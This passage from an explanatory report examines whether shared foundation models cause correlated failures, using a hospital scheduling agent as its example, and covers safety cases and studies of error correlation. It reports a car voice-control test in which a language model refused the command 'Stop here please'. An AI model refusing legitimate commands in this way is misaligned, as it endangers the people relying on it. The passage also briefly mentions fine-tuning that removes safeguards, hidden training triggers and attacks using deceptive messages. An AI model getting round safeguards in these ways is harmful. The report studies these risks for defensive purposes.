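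The answer changes if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. A monoculture is then certain to exclude a whole group, while a polyculture may not. If no algorithm has such a bias, a monoculture cannot exclude a whole group, but a polyculture still can by accident. Hedden and Raghavan find none of these assumptions obviously more realistic than the others, so their argument leaves open how often shared bias does harm in practice. They do see one advantage in sharing an algorithm, because discrimination is easier to find and correct when it comes from a single ranking.

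Kathleen Creel, a co-author of *Picking on the Same Person*, raises a different concern, that software should not deny someone a human reader at every firm. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a human reading can have some value, such as leading to interview practice, but think it usually has little if the person still does not get the job.

Another objection concerns agency, or people's ability to improve their prospects by their own efforts. If every firm uses the same score, learning from a rejection may not help an applicant. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications and experience. A polyculture rewards people for sending more applications, which favours those with more money. People might all try to game a shared algorithm, but a polyculture can make it worthwhile to game one firm's test. Averaging several algorithms into one would make gaming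 harder, because a trick that works on one of them would barely change the average. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that agency gives no general reason to prefer either arrangement.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that several different algorithms together contain more information than one. In simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates chose better people than firms sharing one equally accurate estimate. Firms did better still when they all used an ensemble, the average of their separate estimates. A monoculture can therefore keep the benefit of many opinions if it combines them first. Hedden and Raghavan admit that such an ensemble may be impractical to build, since someone would have to collect all the information the separate firms use. The objection is also weaker when the different algorithms make overlapping errors.

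Hedden and Raghavan find the part of this objection about exploration, or trying options whose quality is uncertain, most compelling. Suppose each customer chooses whichever of two restaurants has the better record. If the better restaurant disappoints its first few customers, everyone who sees those records may avoid it for good. If customers are divided into groups that do not share records, every group is less likely to make the same mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough run, separate groups are together more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option.

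They list several factors that weaken this result. Large platforms deliberately try out uncertain options, customers have different tastes, and some people ignore recommendations. In hiring, firms cannot all employ the same person, so they have to try others. Even so, in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, the polyculture outperformed an ordinary monoculture. An ensemble again hired better people than either, and identified the best candidates about as well as the polyculture.

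How much of this applies to agents depends on what they do. If a hospital has 50 scanner appointments for 60 patients, ten patients will wait whichever model chooses, and the reply about exclusion holds. But there is no fixed limit on the number of operations an agent can cancel by mistake. A flaw in a shared model could cause such mistakes at every hospital that uses it, without leaving any patient better off. Hedden and Raghavan say that their defence relies heavily on jobs and loans being limited and exclusive, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

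Their result about exploration applies more directly to agents that choose products for people, because many customers can buy the same thing. They expect an agent looking for the best restaurant or car to choose whatever looks best now, since nobody wants to buy a worse car to help future customers. An agent that buys without asking also removes one safeguard they mention, a person's ability to ignore the recommendation. Their models compare algorithms that rank options more or less accurately. The models do not include outages, faulty updates or attackers, so they cannot show that a shared model is safe against those.

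### Open weights as a source of diversity

Publishing a model's weights can reduce dependence on a few suppliers. A hospital with its own copy can keep working when the supplier's service stops, and the supplier cannot change that copy overnight. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders can inspect such models for defects and that defenders can adapt them to local threats. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes model weights, produced the framework jointly.

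*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that users of open weights pay for computing, engineering, maintenance and testing instead of the supplier's fees. They may still depend on the developer for better models. An organisation can keep using and training the copy it has, but *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that it may reach a "dead end" if the developer stops publishing new models.

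Having more models also doesn't necessarily make their weaknesses more varied. Developers routinely distil open models from a few leading ones, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports growing evidence that flaws spread through distillation.

Those who favour central control mainly reply that nobody can recall published weights. gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. Users can switch off any filter that comes with such a model, and with enough further training they can undo the safeguards inside it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They also point out that a supplier can repair a hosted model for everyone, but a repair to an open model works only where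 users choose to install it. The Slammer worm's victims had not installed a repair that was already available.

A copy of a model that nobody can withdraw benefits a hospital that fears losing its model, but it is a danger to people whom a criminal might harm with it. Tse and colleagues admit that the contrast with hosted models is "less clean in practice", because customers can sometimes remove a hosted model's safeguards through the supplier's fine-tuning service.

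Developers can reduce the danger before release by removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences available, although a user can still supply the missing information later. Casper and colleagues report mixed results, including a test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work. Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access and offered it through an interface, and published the weights last. This gives the developer time to find and fix flaws, or to decide to keep the model closed, before it publishes weights that it cannot take back.

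## The view that trust must be shown for each deployed system

People who argue for and against shared models both assume that a model has a failure rate. Researchers who hold a third view object that it has none until someone uses it for a particular task. A model that misreads one date in 500 may be good enough to draft letters that a clerk checks, but not to cancel operations on its own. These researchers want evidence about each deployed system, including its prompt, tools, permissions and the people who supervise it.

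### Why a safe model does not make a safe system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, made the best-known case for this view. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model that writes it is never given the page. The model could avoid helping the criminal only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

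Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mostly about misuse. They think the argument holds less strongly for accidents, and they allow exceptions. For example, they think a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material whatever the context. They also agree with Shevlane that a company hosting a model is better placed to monitor how people use it, since hundreds of requests from one account reveal more about a person's intentions than a single request. However, they found little reliable evidence of how well suppliers monitor use. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor did not call work on models useless.

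Cars provide better evidence about accidents. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested Talk2Drive, open-source software for controlling a car by voice. One program turns the driver's speech into text, a language model chooses an action, and the software carries it out. The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four language models.

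When the command was "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. Refusing is usually safe for a chatbot but dangerous in a moving car. In the test of Claude Opus 4.5, the speech program returned no text for an instruction to slow down and move to the right lane, and the model chose the left lane. A rule to do nothing without text would have prevented that error whatever model the car used. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons before it answers, the driver waited up to 105 seconds. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that 30 commands are too few to estimate how often such failures happen. But the failures they found came from how the parts worked together, and a test of the model alone could easily have missed them.

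Tests of other agents support the same conclusion. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites a benchmark on which none of sixteen popular agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents scored 68.4% for the safety of what they wrote but only 30.4% for the safety of what they did. Suppliers have since replaced many of the models behind such agents, so the scores are probably out of date.

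Anyone assessing a system has to decide where it ends. *AI Safety* (2026) describes this boundary as relative, because an agent that has already been assessed can become a component of a larger system that needs its own assessment. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents which are safe separately may not be safe together. For example, a hospital might have one agent that fills empty appointments at short notice and another that sends nurses home when a clinic looks quiet. Both could work as intended, and patients could still arrive at a clinic with no nurses.

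### A safety case for the scheduling agent

The small firm that sells the scheduling agent did not train its model and cannot inspect it. Sketching a safety case can help show what the firm could still prove. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of the method and describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent picks the right clinic". The evidence might be a set of test bookings. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for instance because the test bookings resemble real ones.

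A safety case also has to define the system it covers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends stating what is inside the system, what is out of scope and how the system may change while the claim applies. The firm's case might cover one hospital's outpatient clinics, messages in English, the current prompt and permissions, and one named version of the model, but exclude emergency admissions.

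The main claim could be that fewer than 1 booking in 1,000 contains an error that delays a patient's care. The table breaks this claim into smaller ones and shows who has the evidence for each.

| Claim | Main evidence | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot double-book a scanner | The calendar software rejects overlapping bookings | The firm |
| The agent cannot open medical records | Permission settings, and attempts to get round them | The firm and the hospital |
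| Staff correct most errors before they delay care | Regular checks on a sample of bookings | The hospital |
| The agent almost always picks the right clinic and date | Test bookings that clerks have checked | The firm and the hospital, for one version of the model |
| A deceptive message cannot make the agent cancel someone else's appointment | Identity checks in the software, and attack tests on the model | The firm for the identity checks, and partly the supplier for the model |
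| The model in use is the one the firm tested | Version records and notices of changes | The supplier |
| Training left no hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave | Records of the training data, and tests on the weights | The supplier |

The claims about scanners and medical records are the strongest, because they hold whatever text the model returns. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of control. It treats making every foundation model safe in itself as a remote goal, and proposes that engineers limit a model's authority within a larger system. Removing the agent's permission to cancel operations is therefore better than telling it in the prompt not to cancel them. Feakins and colleagues repeat a comparison of relying on such instructions to having a fox guard a henhouse.

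Fixed rules can catch only errors that ordinary software can recognise. The calendar can detect two patients booked into one scanner at the same time, but not that the agent read "review in six weeks" as "review within six weeks", since both readings lead to a valid booking. To catch errors like this, the firm needs to test the whole agent or have a person check its work.

The firm still cannot establish some claims itself. It can look for hidden triggers by sending the model unusual messages, but it cannot examine the training data or, if the model is closed, the weights. It also depends on the supplier to say when the model changes. Lee and colleagues point out that an aircraft's software stays frozen after certification, whereas a supplier may update a language model without the system owner's control. Feakins and colleagues had similar trouble when they drafted a safety argument for voice-controlled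 steering, and marked parts of it as incomplete, partly because it was unclear how a safety monitor would work.

A supplier's reputation does not fill these gaps. At a conference held by the English accountancy institute ICAEW and reported in its *Assuring AI foundation models* (2025), Franki Hackett of the audit firm Grant Thornton warned against feeling safe just because the vendor is Microsoft and the user follows a well-known security standard. Hackett wanted auditors to look at how the user had set up the model. Christopher Thomas of the Alan Turing Institute added that outsiders have very little scope to examine foundation models, so they have to take more on trust.

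### How other industries reuse parts

Makers of medical devices often use software of unknown provenance (SOUP), which someone else wrote without following medical standards. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (2021) explains that the standard IEC 62304 requires the device maker to specify what the component must do, plan how to integrate and test it, manage the risks, and keep a register of all such components. *On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment* (2021) adds that the maker must consider what hazards a failure could cause and study any published list of the component's known faults.

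The scheduling firm could follow most of these steps. It could require the model to return dates in a fixed format, test whether it does so, and record which version it uses. Getting a list of known faults would be harder. A database developer can publish a list of bugs and the conditions that trigger them, but a model's supplier cannot list every clinical phrase that the model misreads.

Carmakers ask more of the component's developer. They use the term "safety element out of context" for a part designed for an assumed setting rather than a particular vehicle. According to *Certify the Uncertified* (2022), which discusses the car safety standard ISO 26262, the company that installs the part must establish that the maker's assumptions hold in the vehicle. If they don't, it must analyse the consequences.

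*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies a similar method to software that plans a car's path. The software's developer writes down how it expects carmakers to use the planner, how the planner can fall short, and what conditions trigger each shortfall. The carmaker then checks these assumptions against the whole vehicle. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests using a structured safety argument to look for anything the manufacturer may have overlooked about the setting, or the supplier about how its part would fit in.

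A comparable document for a foundation model might give its error rate on dates in clinical letters, list the languages in which that rate holds and the abbreviations it often confuses, and commit the supplier to three months' notice of any change. Suppliers publish model cards, which describe a model and report test results. They also set rules on what customers may do, but a hospital can't learn from a ban on certain uses how reliable the model is in a permitted one.

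Part of the reason is technical, because a foundation model has no full specification and, unlike a path planner, no single purpose. The supplier also has commercial reasons, since a precise promise could expose it to claims from customers and details about training could help its rivals.

Safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks, can also be vague about assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, 2% for its assurance processes. It gave the framework 10% for stating the assumptions behind those processes, based on a single remark that G42's safeguards depend on the assumption that nobody has breached its information security.

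The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) suggests a partial remedy. Suppliers could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about a foundation model, and device manufacturers could refer to it with the supplier's permission. Manufacturers must still evaluate the finished device and not just the model inside it, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared the proposal to an existing scheme for drugs, under which a maker of gel capsules, for example, could keep its ingredients secret.

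According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the file could cover the origin of the training data, known failure modes in healthcare, safeguards, and commitments to announce updates. Such a file would be much closer to the car industry's documents than a typical set of benchmark scores is. The FDA notes that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information, and it asks what would make a voluntary scheme useful. Its discussion paper proposes no rules, and an agent that only books appointments would probably not count as a medical device.

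### How much testing a claim needs

Without better information from the supplier, the firm has to rely heavily on tests of its own. If an agent fails on a proportion p of tasks, and the failures are independent, the chance that it completes n tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than 1 task in 1,000, the firm needs enough tests that an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

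0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, states that after n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence is about 3/n. This approximation is poor for very small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance that an agent failing on 1% of tasks passes |
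|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically none |

Published advice on testing agents is to use far fewer repetitions. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) recommends 50 runs of each test, with no failures, for high-risk work such as handling personal data. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) uses three to five runs per test case and counts a case as passed only if every run succeeds. Both methods use many different cases, so the total number of runs is higher. But even if one case passes all 50 runs, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%. *AgentAssay* (2026) allows for this by adding a third verdict, "inconclusive". In one of its examples, 50 trials are too few to confirm that an agent succeeds even 85% of the time.

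Requiring a perfect score also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails on 1 task in 2,000 fails half as often as the claim allows, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests. The firm can allow a few failures if it runs more tests. To give this agent an 80% chance of passing, with the same protection against a bad agent, the firm would need to run nearly 20,000 tests and allow up to twelve failures.

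The tests must also resemble the real work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that an organisation's existing test cases often don't follow the distribution found in operation. If 2% of patients write in Polish and the agent mishandles half of their messages, its failure rate is at least 1 in 100, but the firm could run 3,000 tests in English without finding the problem. Rewording 300 requests ten times each adds little if all ten versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, those 3,000 tests count as only 300 and support a claim of 1 failure in 100.

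One way to test the agent realistically is to run it alongside the hospital's clerks without letting it make bookings. The FDA calls this shadow deployment in its paper, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A hospital with 200 bookings a day would produce 3,000 tests in 15 days, and clerks would need 100 hours to check the results at two minutes each. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the tests begin, which stops anyone from lowering the standard afterwards.

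A hospital can manage 100 hours of checking once, but it has to start again when the model changes. The firm can't apply the earlier results to the new model without evidence that it is at least as reliable as the old one. Running both models on the same tasks can reveal a large drop in quality, but a small one is hard to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that detecting a two-point improvement in an agent's benchmark score takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. A fall in the success rate from 99.9% to 99% is less than one point, but it means ten times as many failures. Scores that close to 100% vary less from run to run, so the hospital might need fewer runs to detect such a fall.

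For this reason, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, strongly supports this because a study before release covers only one version of the model. Monitoring can keep up with changes, but relying on it exposes patients to errors that nobody has found. It also won't catch a silent failure unless someone checks bookings that look normal.

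High reliability is harder to reach on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and the steps fail independently, it completes a 100-step task 0.999¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 90%. To fail only 1 task in 1,000, it would have to get no more than about 1 step in 100,000 wrong. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, which makes them more reliable than this, but an early mistake can also cause later ones. The firm should test whole bookings, because the reliability of a single step is a poor guide to that of the whole task.

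### What agent builders publish

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 facts they sought about each agent concerned safety, including its safeguards, test results and whether outsiders had tested it. They found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries, or 56%. This share was highest for agents that businesses use to automate their work, at 66%, and lowest for chat assistants, at 44%.

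The builders of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine agents had published capability scores, but only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own foundation models, so none of the builders that depend on another company's model had published such an evaluation.

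These figures measure disclosure, not safety. A builder may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, or shown them only to customers. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 responded in substance. The index also excludes specialised products such as hospital scheduling agents. Still, a buyer writing a safety case from public documents would have found very little to include.

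HubSpot's Breeze, one of the 30, shows how it can be unclear which company is responsible for an agent. It lets a business create an agent by filling in a template, and it runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every way a business will use its agent, and the business can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely on documents about the model alone may be falsely reassured, because many risks depend on an agent's tools and freedom to act.

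### One supplier's tests as a shared blind spot

When builders don't run their own tests, many of them rely on the same ones. If a thousand firms cite one supplier's evaluation in their safety cases, a mistake in that evaluation weakens all thousand cases, even if the firms' products have little else in common.

Even excellent tests by the supplier may miss what matters to a hospital. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concentrated on catastrophic risks, misuse and how far a model can act on its own. A model could do well on tests in all three areas and still confuse two clinical abbreviations.

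Several modest tests can catch more flaws than one very good test if they cover different things. Suppose a supplier's evaluation has a 90% chance of finding a certain flaw. If twenty builders rely on it, there is a 10% chance that none of them learns about the flaw before release. If each builder instead runs its own independent test, with only a 20% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all twenty miss it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. This advantage disappears if the builders all use the same public benchmark. A builder that finds the flaw protects only its own customers unless it tells the supplier or the other builders.

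Even with better testing, a hospital's results for its own system can't show whether that system's failures would coincide with those at other hospitals. A safety case for one hospital need not cover the others. People who want trust shown system by system therefore also need some evidence about whether systems fail together, a concern of critics of monoculture.

### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that researchers can measure, such as whether models from different suppliers make the same mistakes. This also affects whether a hospital can make its agent more reliable by having several models vote or check one another, and whether the gain would justify the extra cost.

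It is also uncertain how many products and rival models one flaw or attack can reach before suppliers repair the damage. Agents add further uncertainty, because many copies of one model may act at once and affect one another in ways that testing a single agent would not reveal.

The views also differ on how much a supplier should be able to interrupt, change or withdraw a model after release. Another open question is who should check a shared model, and how much of what they learn they should have to tell the firms that build on it.

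## Do models from different suppliers fail together?

A hospital with contracts with two suppliers can keep booking appointments when one has an outage. Whether the second model also protects against silent failures depends on how often both models get the same thing wrong.

Joint failure is the share of tasks on which all the models fail, and these failures harm patients whatever their cause. Excess correlation is how much more often models fail together than unconnected models would, and it helps show whether a different model would have done better.

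Suppose two models read a hospital's referral letters. Four-fifths of the letters are clearly typed, and each model misreads 1% of these. The rest are faded faxes, and each model misreads half of them. Within each type of letter, the models' errors are independent. Each model misreads 10.8% of all letters. Both misread about 5%, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.4, because the faxes are hard for both. If their errors were independent across all letters, both would misread only about 1.2% (0.108²).

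Now suppose that both models misread 5% of letters because they learned the wrong meaning of an abbreviation from the same web pages. Patients are as badly off as before, but adding a third model of the same quality would help less if it had learned from those pages too. It would get none of the abbreviations right, whereas it would correctly read half of the faxes that the other two both misread.

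### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used answers already collected by two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions) and Stanford University's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions). The measure excludes agreement on right answers, which any two good models will share.

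Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both models were wrong, the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Nearly every pair agreed more often than expected by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

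The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If three-quarters of all errors fall on one wrong option and an eighth on each of the other two, two unconnected models will give the same wrong answer on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, of the questions they both get wrong, which is almost exactly the HELM figure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for how tempting particular wrong answers are or how difficult the questions are.

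*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure is more striking but has the same problem. The paper attributes the agreement to shared misconceptions, often prompted by an attractive wrong option. An option can be attractive because the question is badly worded or because the models learned the same mistake, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

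Multiple-choice tests can also create agreement that has nothing to do with a question's subject. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the questions that 24 models got right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. It depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without it. This kind of agreement would not carry over to a hospital's agent that writes out a date, because the agent has no answer letters to choose from.

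### Better models, more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes account of how confident each model is. They imagine each model drawing its answer at random according to the probabilities it gives the options, and calculate how often two models would agree. They then compare this with the agreement expected from two unconnected models of the same accuracy:

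similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a score of 1 means they always agree. For example, suppose two models are each certain of every answer and right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and make the same mistake on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

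Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two collections of hard questions, the more capable models' mistakes were more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports a trend in the same direction. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even after they accounted for who developed the models.

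If this trend continues, replacing a poor model with a better one will reduce the number of errors, but a larger proportion of the remaining errors will be common to every supplier. Better models can still fail together less often overall. For example, two models that each err on 20% of questions and share half their errors both fail on 10% of questions, while two that each err on 5% and share four-fifths of their errors both fail on 4%.

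Similarity also causes problems when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions, without giving the markers the correct answers. Models that were more similar to their marker received higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because good models tend to resemble good markers, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained for each marker after the researchers controlled for it. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model from Meta.

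A model used as a marker favours models from its own supplier, but it will also accept a wrong answer from a rival's model if it makes the same mistake itself. The firm behind the scheduling agent would therefore overestimate how well the agent performs if it used a second model, instead of clerks, to check the 3,000 test bookings in its safety case. The experiment shows that similarity and high marks are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Goel and colleagues say that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

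### Questions without answer options

Models seldom choose from a list of options in everyday use, so tests with open answers are a better guide to how they perform there. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, which changed little when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

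The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Both models' errors therefore contain the same outcome, which makes them move together even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Imagine two people who ignore the questions and pick random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.04. The correlation between their errors is

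0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

This is higher than for any pair of models in the study. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that range from earlier research rather than measuring it on these questions. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a more convincing sign of shared error.

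*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) deals with this problem better. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave 15 small and medium-sized open-weight models 529 estimation questions that people can answer only by rough reasoning, such as how many piano tuners work in a large city. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of 1. Each model answered each question about 350 times, which let them separate the model's consistent error on a question from chance variation.

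The consistent errors had an average correlation of 0.83 between pairs of models. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure, and methods that limit their influence gave 0.64 to 0.67. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, switching from one to the other at about two million. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this tendency, the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69, so these correlations, unlike those between forecasts, cannot come mainly from a trend that follows the true answer.

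Fortuna and Bertalanič do not claim to know the cause. The models may have learned from similar text, or the questions may mislead anyone who attempts them. Errors in the answer key would also make every model appear to err in the same direction, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average error by only about 5%. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families.

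### What a change of supplier buys

Other researchers have found a family effect, though usually a small one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examines whether pairs of models accept the same false claims. The study used 15 open-weight models from five families and read each model's verdict with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The table lists the result alongside those of other studies.

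| Study | Measure | Same supplier or family | Different supplier or family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Same answer when both are wrong, for models of average accuracy | 62% | 60% |
| Chen, mixed questions | Correlation of errors | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Correlation of errors | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Correlation of errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Correlation of errors | No clear difference | No clear difference |

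On HELM, accuracy mattered much more than the supplier. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on 13.5 percentage points more of their shared errors, while coming from the same company adds 2.2 points. In the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy adds only about 5 points, while sharing a company adds 6.6 and sharing an underlying architecture adds 7.6. Switching suppliers can therefore reduce the agreement, particularly if the new model has a different architecture, but most of it remains.

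A lower correlation also does less for patients than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues use a standard formula for joint failure, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors:

joint failure = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each fail on 10% of tasks and their errors have a correlation (r) of 0.36, both fail on 4.2% of tasks. Lowering r to 0.26, the improvement Gorbett and colleagues measured, reduces this to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while leaving r at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%. In their data, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another type of probe, the figures were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families, so mixing families did not help.

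Differences between individual pairs were far larger, with joint failure ranging from 0.5% to 29%. A buyer can therefore benefit greatly from choosing the right pair, but knowing the suppliers is little help in finding it.

The way models write may be a better clue to whether they fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with a program that shortens text by finding repeated patterns. Two models' answers share patterns if they shrink more when compressed together than separately. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of this similarity that came only from the answers' length and the characters they used.

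Models with less in common on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.22, after controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in what their answers meant. More refined versions of the measure reached about −0.34. Once Tieman and Markou controlled for the compression measure, differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors. The effect is modest, and the measure doesn't explain why models are similar. However, a buyer can calculate it from ordinary answers, without knowing how a supplier trained its model.

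Shared training data is one plausible reason models from different suppliers would fail together, as the 2022 experiments by Bommasani and colleagues suggest. Suppliers of large models publish little about their training data, so outsiders cannot run the same comparison on the models hospitals would buy.

### How much agreement to expect

When two students give the same wrong answer, a teacher cannot tell whether one copied the other without some idea of how often two honest students would make the same mistake. If most of the class fell for the same trick question, the matching answers are little evidence of copying.

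Researchers call such an idea a null model. It describes how often models would agree if only certain stated factors connected them, and any further agreement counts as excess correlation. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that findings of monoculture depend on which factors the null model includes. They are well placed to make this criticism because Garg co-wrote Kim and colleagues' study and Raghavan helped to prove that firms can lose by sharing a more accurate algorithm.

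The null models in the 2025 studies allow for each model's accuracy but treat every question as equally hard. Jo and colleagues added difficulty by borrowing a method that psychologists use to analyse exams. The method gives model j an ability θⱼ. It also gives question i one number, dᵢ, for how easy the question is and another, aᵢ, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is then

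P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The analyst subtracts this predicted chance from the actual result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If two models are connected in some way that ability and difficulty do not explain, the remainders will still be correlated.

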